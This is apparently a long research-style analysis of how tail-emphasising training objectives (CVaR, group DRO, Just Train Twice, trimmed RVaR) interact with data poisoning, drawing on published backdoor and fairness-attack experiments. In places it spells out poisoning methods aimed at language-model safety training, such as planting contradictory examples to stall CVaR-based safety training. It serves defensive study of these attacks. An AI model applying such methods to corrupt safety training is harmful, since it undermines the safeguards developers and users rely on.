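Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the yes-or-no test of robustness. The classical definition counts two distributions as close if only a small share of the probability has moved, however far it has moved. Changing 0.01% of losses from 5 to 5 million is therefore a tiny change. A measure that hardly responds to such changes must be nearly insensitive to the tail, which is undesirable in a measure of tail risk. CVaR, the ordinary mean and far more sensitive measures also all fail the test, which doesn't distinguish between them.

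Krätschmer and colleagues instead add a second term to the distance between two distributions, the difference between the distributions' averages of |L|^p, where L is the loss. With p = 1, moving 0.01% of losses to 5 million adds about 500 to the distance, so the change no longer counts as small. They take the smallest p at which small changes in the data cause only small changes in the estimate, and define the index of robustness as 1/p. A measure that needs a larger p is more sensitive to extreme losses and so has a lower index. The index runs from 0, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for robustness in the classical sense.

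They prove no convex measure that depends only on the distribution can score above 1, and that CVaR scores exactly 1. By their formula, chi-square DRO scores 1/2, because it needs a finite average of squared losses, and exponential tilting scores 0, because no power of the loss is enough to control it. This order matches how fast an example's weight can grow with its loss under each method.

The index is less informative about poisoning. It is 1 for CVaR whether the tail fraction is 1% or 100%, even though a planted loss moves CVaR a hundred times as much at 1%. An attacker also has no reason to keep the change small in the new distance. Krätschmer and colleagues' case is strong for measurement errors, which rarely produce a loss of 5 million, but it applies to an attacker only if something limits the size of a planted loss.

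### Losses with a maximum

There is often a limit on how extreme a single example's score or loss can be. An error rate counts each example as 0 or 1, many reward models give scores within a fixed range, and some trainers cap the loss. Even without a cap, the loss −ln p reaches 20 only when the model gives the right answer a probability of about 2 in a billion.

No estimate can then go to infinity, so the definition of breakdown has to change. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) uses a version in which an estimate breaks down when contamination drives it to the edge of its possible values. If B is the largest possible loss, the CVaR reaches B only when every example in the tail has a loss of B, so an attacker must plant 102 examples in the safety set, the same number as for the VaR. The mean can't reach B while any clean example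 has a lower loss. Bounding the losses therefore raises the breakdown point from zero to α for the CVaR and from zero to 100% for the mean.

An attacker may not need to go that far. Ke and Avella Medina (2026) consider the classical breakdown point too pessimistic. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, they ask how many observations someone has to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. Their formulas are for a different family of estimators, but their definition also applies to the three measures here. The table assumes that losses can't exceed 20 and that the attacker replaces the easiest of the 10,000 examples with ones that have a loss of 20.

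| Measure | Clean value | Overwritten examples needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 1% | 5.61 | 37 |
| VaR, α = 1% | 4.61 | About 99 |
| Mean | 1 | About 500 |

Of the mean, VaR and CVaR, only the VaR is robust in the classical sense, yet it is easier to double than the mean. Ke and Avella Medina also ask how far a given number of changes can move an estimate. Overwriting 20 examples raises the CVaR from 5.61 to 8.66 and the mean from 1 to 1.04.

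### Taking places in the tail

Since CVaR training weights all tail examples equally, the number of places an attacker holds matters more than the size of the losses. After the attacker adds k examples, the tail has α(N + k) places. To hold a share s of them, the attacker needs

k ≥ sαN / (1 − sα)

With 10,000 clean examples and α = 1%, 51 planted examples hold half the tail and 102 fill it.

If planted examples make up half the tail, and their gradients are equal in length and opposite in direction to the genuine ones, the attacker can cancel everything the genuine tail would teach. More sophisticated averaging within the tail can't solve this, because nobody can tell from the values alone which half is genuine. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that one half is the best possible breakdown point for any estimator that shifts along with the data when someone adds a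 constant to every value.

| Tail fraction | 10,000 clean examples: half / all of the tail | 1,000,000 clean examples: half / all of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 / 11 | 501 / 1,002 |
| 1% | 51 / 102 | 5,026 / 10,102 |
| 10% | 527 / 1,112 | 52,632 / 111,112 |
| 100% (ordinary training) | 10,000 / impossible | 1,000,000 / impossible |

When the tail fraction α is small, the attacker needs about αN/2 examples to fill half the tail and αN to fill all of it. To hold half the weight under ordinary training, the attacker needs almost 200 times as many examples as under CVaR training with a 1% tail. The number needed to take over the tail grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas the number needed for a simple backdoor barely rose with dataset size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A larger dataset is therefore a much better defense against a tail takeover than against a backdoor. That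 protection disappears if the developer shrinks α as the dataset grows, for instance by always training on the worst 100 examples.

If a trainer draws 100 examples at a time and uses the worst 1% of each batch, the tail is a single example. Suppose the planted examples are harder than all the genuine ones. With 51 of them in the dataset, about 40% of batches contain at least one, so the attacker gets about 40% of the weight, compared with half if the tail were taken from the whole dataset. With 102 planted examples, the attacker gets about 64% instead of all of it. Small batches make a complete takeover much harder but give little protection against a partial one.

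The planted examples also need high enough losses. To make up half the tail, 51 planted examples need losses above about 5.31, a level that about 50 genuine examples also exceed. To fill the whole tail, 102 planted examples need higher losses than every genuine example, which means a loss of nearly 10 in a typical sample. Their losses also have to stay that high, even though training pushes them down.

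An attacker can keep the losses on planted examples high by making the examples contradict one another. Suppose all 102 have the same prompt but each has a different one-word answer. The model's probabilities for these answers can't add up to more than 1, so neither the average loss on them nor the CVaR can fall below ln 102, or 4.62. Once every genuine loss is at or below that level, a trainer who minimises only the CVaR gains nothing by improving the model on genuine examples. At a loss of 4.62, the model gives the correct refusal a probability of only about 1%.

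An attacker could stop safety training from working this way with little effort, and none of the 102 answers would have to be harmful. But a developer who looks for repeated prompts would easily find the attack. If the attacker rewords each prompt to avoid detection, the model can learn the answers one by one, and the minimum no longer holds. Adding an ordinary average to the objective would also keep some weight on the genuine examples.

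### Small groups under fairness constraints

Computer scientists have worked out in detail the closely related problem of learning a classifier that must treat groups equally when some of the data are corrupt. An example is a classifier that approves or refuses requests in two languages, one of them rare. Equal treatment could mean demographic parity, which requires it to approve the same share of requests in both languages, or equal opportunity, which requires this only among requests that deserve approval.

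Both rules are sensitive to planted data because a rate within a small group depends on few examples. If the group makes up a share r of the clean data and the attacker puts every planted example into it, the planted examples become a share

ε / ((1 − ε)r + ε)

of the group. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove that this is also the most by which the attacker can change the group's apparent approval rate. With ε at 0.2%, the limit is 0.4 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data, 17 points for a group of 1%, and 50 points for a group of 0.2%. A group is still slightly harder to take over than a tail of the same size. Planted examples add to the group without removing anyone, whereas in a tail each one pushes a genuine example out.

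Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that some of this damage is unavoidable. In their model, each example has probability ε of being selected for corruption, and the attacker can rewrite the selected examples with full knowledge of the data and the learning algorithm. They construct two possible worlds that differ only on two rare kinds of input. In each world, the attacker plants mirror images of those inputs so that the corrupted data look the same in both. The learner must choose between two classifiers, each right for one world and wrong for the other. It cannot tell which world is real, however much data it has, so any algorithm chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

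A wrong choice raises the gap between the groups' approval rates by

ε / (2r(1 − r)(1 − ε))

up to a maximum of 100 percentage points. At ε = 1%, this is 2 points if the groups are equal in size and 11 points if the smaller one makes up 5% of the data. It reaches the maximum when the smaller group makes up about 0.5%. The error rate rises by only about 1 point in the first two cases. Konstantinov and Lampert also construct cases in which the attacker makes the classifier unfair without reducing its accuracy at all. A developer who monitored only average performance would see nothing wrong.

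Blum and colleagues reply that much of the difficulty comes from forcing the learner to choose from a fixed list of classifiers. They instead let the learner replace a classifier's decision with a weighted coin flip, with some probability set for each group. If planted data make a fair classifier look unfair to the small group, the learner can override just enough decisions in that group to satisfy the constraint on the corrupted data. A smaller group may need a larger share of its decisions overridden, but the group also contains fewer people. These effects cancel, so under demographic parity the overrides affect at most 2ε/(1 − ε) of all decisions, or about 0.4% when ε is 0.2%.

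Randomness helps more with some constraints than with others. The table shows how much overall accuracy an attacker can make the learner lose, ignoring constant factors.

| Constraint | Requirement | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | ε |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities match actual frequencies in each group | At most ε, if the learner can regroup its predictions after the attack |
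| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among requests that deserve approval | √ε |
| Equalised odds | The same, and equal approval rates among requests that don't | A constant, however small ε is |
| Predictive parity | Equal shares of approvals that are correct | A constant, however small ε is |

The square root makes a big difference when ε is small, since √ε is about 4.5% when ε is 0.2%. The worst case for equal opportunity involves a small group making up a share √ε of the data. The attacker takes requests from this group that deserve refusal and plants copies labelled as deserving approval. Planted copies amounting to a share ε of all the data make up roughly 2√ε of the group's apparent approvals. The learner can approve these requests, which ruins its accuracy on the small group, or refuse them and also refuse a similar share of deserving requests in the large group to keep the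 rates equal.

Poisoning does more damage under equalised odds. If a group makes up a share ε of the data, the attacker can copy every example in it and reverse the label. No classifier can then distinguish the group's requests that deserve approval from those that don't, so it has to approve both kinds at the same rate. Equalised odds requires it to do the same in the large group, where a classifier that could have been perfect now makes errors half the time.

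Blum and colleagues' more optimistic results concern accuracy over the whole population. They acknowledge that a learner can sometimes keep the best possible overall accuracy even when almost all the information about the small group is lost. These results therefore give little assurance to a developer whose small group is a rare and dangerous kind of request.

They also informally discuss minimising the error of the worst-off group, which is close to what group DRO does. An attacker who can contaminate as many examples as a group contains can keep that group's error high whatever the learner does. If the attacker adds a reversed copy of each of a group's 100 genuine examples, the average log loss on the group can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Bringing any other group's average loss below 0.69 then doesn't improve the pure group DRO objective. A model can reach 0.69 by giving every correct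 answer a probability of 50%.

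## Experiments in which extra weight strengthened the attack

Tail-emphasising training helps an attacker only if it gives extra weight to the planted examples. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on image classifiers and found that both gave extra weight to nearly all the planted images. In the most extreme case, a backdoor worked on 97.7% of test images when the planted images got extra weight and on 0.3% when they did not.

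### Poisoning Just Train Twice and GEORGE

The researchers used two standard datasets. Waterbirds contains 4,795 training photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, most of them against a matching background. A model can therefore do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds on land, which make up just over 1% of the images. CelebA contains 162,770 photographs of faces, which the model must classify as blond or not blond. The smallest group is blond men, at 0.9% of the images.

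Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images that a first model gets wrong. Here, each of those images counted 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA. GEORGE also starts with an ordinary model. Within each class, it clusters the images that this model represents similarly, then applies group DRO to the clusters.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried three attacks:

- The backdoor attack puts a small white square in the corner of images from common groups and gives them the wrong label, so that a landbird on land becomes a "waterbird". It succeeds on a test image if the model classifies the image correctly without the square and wrongly with it.
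- The subpopulation attack plants mislabelled images without a trigger to reduce accuracy on one group. Its success rate is the relative drop in that accuracy.
- The clean-label attack slightly alters genuine images from the smallest group and keeps their correct labels. Its aim is to make the model misclassify five chosen test images.

Planted images made up 2% of the training data in the subpopulation attack and 1% in the other two attacks. One per cent is about 48 images in Waterbirds and 1,600 in CelebA.

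To isolate the effect of the extra weight, the researchers ran each method first as published, then with no planted images on the list for extra weight, and finally with all of them on it. The planted images stayed in the training data throughout. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method, dataset and attack | Planted images selected for extra weight | Smallest genuine group selected | Attack success: as published | No poison upweighted | All poison upweighted |
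|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 20.9% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% | 16.5% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, clean-label | 100% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

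The methods selected a large share of the smallest group's images, as intended, but an even larger share of the planted images. They selected at most 12.5% of the images from common groups. A developer who checked only worst-group accuracy on CelebA would not have noticed the problem, because it was 79.3% with the published method and 79.2% when the planted images got no extra weight.

The clean-label result is much weaker. With five target images and three runs, the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is a single image. A repeat with 100 targets gave 8.6% and 5.6%, a small but more reliable difference. Just Train Twice selected all the planted images in this attack, which is unsurprising because they genuinely belonged to the group it is meant to find.

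### How much of this is due to extra weight

Keeping the planted images off the list gives them less weight than ordinary training would, because the genuine images on the list still gain weight and every other image loses some. At the selection rates in the Waterbirds backdoor test, the planted images got about 11% of the total weight under Just Train Twice as published and about 0.1% when the researchers took them off the list. Ordinary training would have given them 1%. On CelebA the corresponding shares are about 7.5%, 0.2% and 1%. The comparison shows that weight matters a great deal, but it probably exaggerates the difference between Just Train Twice and ordinary training.

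Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared the subpopulation attack on CelebA with the same attack under ordinary training, but they did not report that baseline for the backdoor.

| Share of data poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 81.7% |
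| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

This is the study's best evidence that tail emphasis creates a weakness that ordinary training doesn't have. Small amounts of poison did little damage, though. At 0.2% poison (over 300 images), the target group lost 2.4% of its accuracy, while Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 36 points. At 2%, the attack removed nearly all of that benefit.

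The backdoor on Waterbirds also grew stronger with more poison. Its success rate under Just Train Twice was 3.5% with 0.4% of the data poisoned, 9.6% with 0.6%, 16.8% with 0.8% and 59.8% with 2%, although the last figure varied greatly between runs. Without extra weight for the planted images, the success rate never rose above 0.6%. Using a larger network raised the success rate at 1% poison from 20.4% to 70.6%.

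### Why a smaller multiplier helped the attacker

One appendix result seems to contradict the main finding. When the researchers reduced the multiplier for selected images on Waterbirds, the backdoor became more effective.

| Multiplier | Attack success | Overall accuracy | Planted images' share of the weight (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.6% | 91.5% | 8% |
| 50 | 28.8% | 91.9% | 10% |
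| 100 | 20.4% | 86.7% | 11% |
| 150 | 29.4% | 73.2% | 11% |

The last column shows why a smaller multiplier didn't weaken the attack much. Just Train Twice selected about 8% of all the images, and these had most of the total weight at every setting, so lowering the multiplier hardly reduced the attacker's share.

It doesn't explain why the attack was three times as successful at a multiplier of 20 as at 100. A possible reason is that the model also needs ordinary images to learn the backdoor. The planted images show landbirds on land with a white square and are labelled "waterbird". The model learns from ordinary images of landbirds on land that this label goes with the square and not with the background. If the ordinary images have too little weight, the model may start to call any landbird on land a waterbird. That doesn't count as a success for the backdoor, because the model makes the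 same mistake without the square. The fall in overall accuracy at high multipliers fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a similar effect in language models and an image classifier. Models trained only on a small set of poisoned examples could fail to learn a backdoor, but learned it reliably when the researchers mixed in clean examples with the same task and format. They use a toy model to show how clean examples can reveal which feature is the trigger.

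CVaR training gives weight only to the hardest examples. This may increase a planted example's influence, but it may also remove the clean examples that would teach the model to respond only to the trigger. The backdoor could then be weaker, or it could also activate on ordinary inputs and be easier to notice.

### A theorem about loss thresholds

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, planted examples are harder for the first model than any genuine group. Suppose there are two possible labels and the first model gives the correct label an average probability of p in some group. If an attacker copies examples from that group and flips their labels, the model gives the flipped labels an average probability of 1 − p.

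The attacker does best by copying the easiest group and flipping its labels. If p is 0.95 for that group, the flipped copies average 0.05, which makes them harder than even a hard minority group of genuine examples that averages 0.20. The flipped copies are harder than every genuine group as long as the model is more confident in the easiest group's correct labels than in any group's flipped labels. This condition is reasonable when there is too little poison to change the first model much.

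Averages alone don't guarantee that a particular planted example has a higher loss than a particular genuine one. Let D be half the gap between the two averages, and let σ be the standard deviation of the probabilities, which the theorem assumes is the same for both groups. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall far to one side of its average. It implies that each example lies on its own group's side of the midpoint with a probability of at least D²/(σ² + D²). If the two examples are independent, then

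P(planted loss > genuine loss) ≥ [D² / (σ² + D²)]²

With averages of 0.05 and 0.20, D is 0.075, and σ must be at most about 0.017 to guarantee that the planted example has the higher loss 90% of the time. Probabilities from a neural network usually vary much more than that within a group. But the inequality covers the worst possible distribution, so the ordering may still hold in practice without the guarantee.

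The assumptions of equal variances and independence matter little. The same argument works with a separate variance for each group, and without independence, adding the two probabilities of failure gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The assumption that the attacker flips labels in the easiest group matters more, and the researchers tested it with the backdoor on CelebA.

| Group that the planted images came from | Average loss with correct labels, before poisoning | Attack success |
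|---|---|---|
| Men who are not blond | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Women who are not blond | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.1% |

The attack fails with blond men because the model already tends to classify them as not blond, so the flipped label is easy for it to learn. But the attacker doesn't need to find the easiest group. Choosing images at random from one class, without knowing the groups, still gave success rates of 90.7% and 97.3% for the two classes.

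The theorem also assumes that planted images look like the genuine images from the same group. This is true of the subpopulation attack, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover the backdoor attacks, because a model can learn to treat images with a white square differently. However, the selection rates show that the first model had not yet learned to recognise the square.

When all its conditions hold, the theorem proves that the planted examples tend to have higher losses than genuine minority examples, so losses could still help tell the two apart. A method that gives extra weight to everything above one threshold can't include the minority examples without the poison, but a method that also excludes everything above a second, higher threshold might.

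### Removing poison also removes the minority

Defences against poisoning can make the opposite mistake and remove rare but genuine examples. The defence EPIc repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, it removed nearly all the planted images, but it also removed images from the smallest genuine group at a similar rate, and images from the common groups much more slowly.

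The researchers compared the published version of EPIc with one they modified to keep all minority images. On a random tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the published version and 54.8% with the modified one. Overall accuracy was about 94% with both, so it did not reflect the published version's lower worst-group accuracy.

The damage shrank as the dataset grew. The gap was 14.3 points with a tenth of CelebA, 9.2 with a fifth, 3.9 with half and 2.3 with the full dataset. The last gap was smaller than the variation between runs, as were most of the gaps on Waterbirds. The published version did worse in every comparison, but the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from the small samples of CelebA.

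Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and send updates to a shared model. Defences in this setting limit the effect of unusual updates. Taking the median of the updates instead of their average reduced worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points but did not reduce overall accuracy. Using a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, reduced worst-group accuracy by 45.7 points and overall accuracy by 10.6. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* reports that many of the defences it evaluated also made models less fair in exchange for robustness.

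One remedy is to combine the two kinds of method. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used EPIc to flag suspicious images in Waterbirds, then kept Just Train Twice from giving those images extra weight. EPIc flagged more images when it ran for longer.

| When EPIc stopped | Worst-group accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| After 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% |
| After 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% |
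| After 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Perfect flagging of poison only | 81.4% | 0.5% |

The combination helped somewhat. Stopping after 5 epochs (passes through the data) cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 5 points. But the researchers could not get the success rate below 1% without losing over 35 points of worst-group accuracy. EPIc and Just Train Twice both look for examples that stand out, so they tend to find the same ones. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) describes the underlying conflict between methods for noisy labels, which assume that low-loss examples are probably correct, and methods for neglected groups, which assume that high-loss examples are the important ones.

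### Similar tests with other methods

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments with the same methods, but several have studied related forms of extra weight. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained simple models on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, with and without requiring equalised odds between Black and white defendants. Such a requirement gives a small group more weight than its size alone would.

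The constrained models lost noticeably more accuracy than the unconstrained ones, even when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records to add. With planted records equal to 20% of the clean data, the constrained models did little better than always predicting the more common label. The most effective attack put most of its records in the smallest subgroup. Unconstrained models effectively ignored these records, getting nearly all of them wrong, but models with a strict constraint fitted almost 40% of them. This agrees with Blum and colleagues' finding that equalised odds is especially vulnerable, although 20% is a large amount of poisoned data.

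Active learning, in which a model picks the unlabelled examples it is least certain about and people then label them for training, gives a cleaner comparison. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted images with a faint wave pattern among unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The planted images made up 0.5% of the pool, and people labelled them correctly. The model could select 10% of the pool in total.

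Random selection picked 8.6% of the planted images, and the backdoor worked 16.4% of the time. Selection by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, picked 29.1% of them, and the backdoor worked 29.7% of the time. When the attacker also altered the images to make the model less certain about them, entropy selection picked 89.4%, and the backdoor worked 43.7% of the time. The planted images' share of the newly labelled data was then about ten times as high as under random selection, but the backdoor worked less than three times as often.

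The attacker needed access to the model for this. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images for one model and used them against another, uncertainty-based selection picked up no more of them than random selection did. The model also had trouble learning a second type of trigger, which worked only about 10% of the time even when every planted image got into the training data, so selecting more of those images could not have made the attack succeed.

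Research on datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones suggests that rarity helps an attacker even without extra weight. *RPP* (2026) kept the number of planted images constant and found that attack success rose consistently as class sizes became more unequal. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) notes that planted images dominate a rare class if the attacker uses its label as the target. A training method that gave every class the same total weight would then give the planted images most of that class's weight.

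Random labelling errors can also undermine methods that give extra weight to rare or extreme examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 30% of the Waterbirds labels reduced worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2% under group DRO and from 88.3% to 52.9% under Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR). AFR retrains a model's last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. Some of this loss would probably occur under ordinary training too, but the paper doesn't report results for ordinary training with the same errors.

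Jo and colleagues' own method dropped much less, from 90.9% to 85.3%. It ignores the loss and gives extra weight to images that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set from the neglected groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on trusted examples with group labels, and its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. These results show that a method can favour rare groups without favouring errors. However, both studies tested random errors, whereas an attacker could plant images that closely resemble the reference set.

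### From image classifiers to safety training

The image experiments show that a method for finding difficult examples can detect planted ones more reliably than the genuine failures it was designed to find. This likely applies to language models too, because planted harmful answers also tend to start with high losses.

The success rates are much less informative. The Waterbirds backdoor reached a 20.4% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned, but the final training run lasted up to 100 epochs, so a single planted image, with its extra weight, could count up to 10,000 times. Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few epochs. Just Train Twice also keeps its weights fixed, unlike CVaR training. Image classification has no counterpart to RLHF, in which the model learns from its own responses.

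A classifier with two labels also makes the attacker's task unusually simple, because any mistake on a landbird produces the label the attacker wants, while a language model can fail to refuse in countless ways. But Souly and colleagues showed that language models have learned backdoors from a few dozen to a few hundred examples under ordinary training. An attacker targeting a language model may therefore depend less on extra weight than in the image experiments, where the backdoor almost never worked without it.

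Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran one small test of the subpopulation attack on AFR that seems to involve text. They identify the dataset as MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in their discussion, but as CelebA in a caption. MultiNLI is more likely, because ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68% to 70%, far above its results on CelebA. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack reduced accuracy on the target group by 14.4% under AFR and 5.3% under ordinary training. With 0.5% poisoned, the reductions were 2.1% and 1.0%. The model classified sentences rather than writing them, so even this test is fairly different from safety training.

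Two studies of instruction tuning, which teaches language models to follow requests, come closer. Developers often score candidate examples for quality and train only on the best. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) examines an attacker who writes several versions of each poisoned example, scores them with the developer's selection method or a faithful copy, and submits the highest-scoring version that still carries the harmful content. Selection can then increase the poisoned share of the data. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) points out that most earlier poisoning research assumed that planted examples go straight into the training data. It also notes that harmless-looking examples can pass content filters and still weaken a model's safety.

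These selection methods favour examples that appear to be high quality, whereas tail-emphasising training gives more weight to examples with high loss, so an attacker would need to plant different examples for each. In both cases, being able to calculate the scores in advance helps the attacker. An attacker poisoning the fine-tuning of an open-weight model can download the model and calculate each example's starting loss before submitting it.

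## Discarding the highest losses before averaging the tail

In the image experiments, planted examples tended to have higher losses than the genuine failures. A trainer can therefore set a second threshold above the first, discard every loss over it, and average the rest of the tail. This works well against planted examples with very high losses. But it also discards the worst genuine failures, and an attacker who knows roughly where the second threshold is can plant examples with losses below it.

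### An average between two thresholds

The range value at risk (RVaR) is the average loss between two tail thresholds. Fissler and Ziegel (2020), in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*, credit it to Cont and colleagues, who wanted a compromise between the robustness of the VaR and the CVaR's sensitivity to the size of large losses. The trainer ranks the losses, discards the highest share δ (the trimmed share), and averages the rest of the worst share α:

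RVaR = (α × CVaR_α − δ × CVaR_δ) / (α − δ)

The whole tail contributes α × CVaR_α to the overall average loss, and the discarded part contributes δ × CVaR_δ. The RVaR equals the CVaR when δ = 0 and approaches the VaR as δ approaches α.

In the set of 10,000 safety examples, with α at 1% and δ at 0.2%, the trainer discards the worst 20 examples and averages the next 80. The CVaR is 5.605 for the worst 1% and 7.215 for the worst 0.2%, so the RVaR is (0.05605 − 0.01443) / 0.008, or 5.20.

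Replacing 20 easy examples with planted ones that each had a loss of 20 raised the CVaR to 8.66. Trimming the highest 0.2% of losses removes just the 20 planted examples. The 80 worst genuine examples remain in the tail, and their average loss is 5.83, which is 4% above the clean CVaR. This average would stay the same even if the attacker raised the planted losses to 20,000.

The influence function follows from the formula, because the influence of a weighted difference is the same weighted difference of the influences:

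IF(z) = [(z − VaR_α)₊ − (z − VaR_δ)₊] / (α − δ) − c

The constant c, which equals 1 here, makes the influence average zero over the clean data. Between the thresholds 4.61 and 6.21, the influence rises linearly. Above 6.21, the two terms in z cancel and the influence stays at about 200, whereas the CVaR's influence has no limit. The table shows the effect of adding one example.

| Added loss | Change in the CVaR | Change in the RVaR |
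|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.004 | +0.005 |
| 6 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| 10 | +0.054 | +0.020 |
| 20 | +0.154 | +0.020 |
| 100 | +0.954 | +0.020 |

Trimming slightly increases the influence of an added example with a loss of 5 or 6. The trainer now averages over 80 examples instead of 100, so each example between the thresholds gets 125 times its normal share of the weight, up from 100 times.

The protection ends when the attacker plants more examples than the trainer discards. With 21 planted examples, one survives the trimming, and the attacker can raise the RVaR without limit by raising that example's loss. An attacker could also push the RVaR down to the lowest possible loss by filling a share 1 − α of the data with easy examples. As Fissler and Ziegel note, the breakdown point is therefore the smaller of the discarded share δ and 1 − α, or min(δ, 1 − α). In this example it is 0.2%, compared with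 zero for the CVaR and 1% for the VaR.

### The price on clean data

Without an attacker, the discarded examples are all genuine, and discarding them lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on how heavy the tail is. The table compares the exponential losses with a Pareto distribution of index 2, in which the share of losses above x is 1/x² for x above 1.

| Trimmed share δ | Exponential losses | Pareto losses |
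|---|---|---|
| 0 (CVaR) | 5.61 | 20.0 |
| 0.1% | 5.35 | 15.2 |
| 0.2% | 5.20 | 13.8 |
| 0.5% | 4.91 | 11.7 |

Trimming the highest 0.2% of losses lowers the estimated tail average by 7% for exponential losses and by 31% for Pareto losses. In the Pareto case, the worst 20 examples account for 45% of the total loss in the tail. Trimming therefore lowers the estimate most when a few catastrophes dominate the risk, which is also when a developer has the best reason to emphasise the tail.

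A developer who knew the shape of the tail could correct a biased estimate. The problem is more serious in training because, as with a hard cap on the loss, the model learns nothing directly from a discarded example. While the model improves on other examples, the discarded one stays near the top of the ranking, and the trainer discards it again. This is useful if the example is planted, but if it is a genuine failure, the model may never learn to avoid it unless it happens to learn the same lesson from similar examples below the cut.

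Trimming also makes the measure incoherent, so checking parts of a system separately can miss a risk, as it can with the VaR. If the AI agent's two tools from the earlier example each failed in 0.15% of tasks, the RVaR with δ at 0.2% would be zero for each tool but about 12.5 for both together.

### Training on a ranked range

Machine learning has its own version of RVaR, the average of ranked range, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, introduced as a training objective. If L₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest loss, the trainer minimises

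(L₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + L₍ₖ₎) / (k − m)

With m = 20 and k = 100, this is the RVaR of the safety set. The objective is harder to minimise than the CVaR because it is not convex, even when each example's loss is. It is the difference between two convex functions, the sum of the top k losses and the sum of the top m. Hu and colleagues use an established algorithm for such differences:

1. Find the m examples with the highest losses and add up their gradients.
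2. Replace the sum of those m losses with a straight-line approximation that has this gradient.
3. Subtract the approximation from the sum of the top k losses, minimise the result, and return to step 1.

Each problem in step 3 is convex if the individual losses are convex, and the objective never rises from one round to the next. The algorithm may still stop at a point that isn't the best overall.

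Hu and colleagues say that their method can "completely eliminate the influence of outliers" if the trainer knows what proportion of the data is outliers. A later survey, *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022), repeats the claim, but it is true only if the outliers have the highest losses. Random errors often do, but an attacker can choose poisoned examples that don't.

*Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (Hu, Ying and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, compares the method with averaging the top k losses, which is CVaR training under another name. On five small datasets with 432 to 5,404 examples, the ranked range always had the lower error rate. With logistic loss, it reduced the rate from 16.8% to 12.7% on one dataset and from 24.2% to 22.0% on another, but by less than one percentage point on the other three. With k fixed, discarding more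 examples first lowered the error rate and then raised it.

These experiments used simple linear models and no deliberate poisoning, but the theoretical case for trimming is more general. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) studies the same objective for models that predict a number. It proves that, under certain conditions, a small change in the distribution of the data can cause only a small change in the trained parameters if and only if the trainer discards some share of the highest losses.

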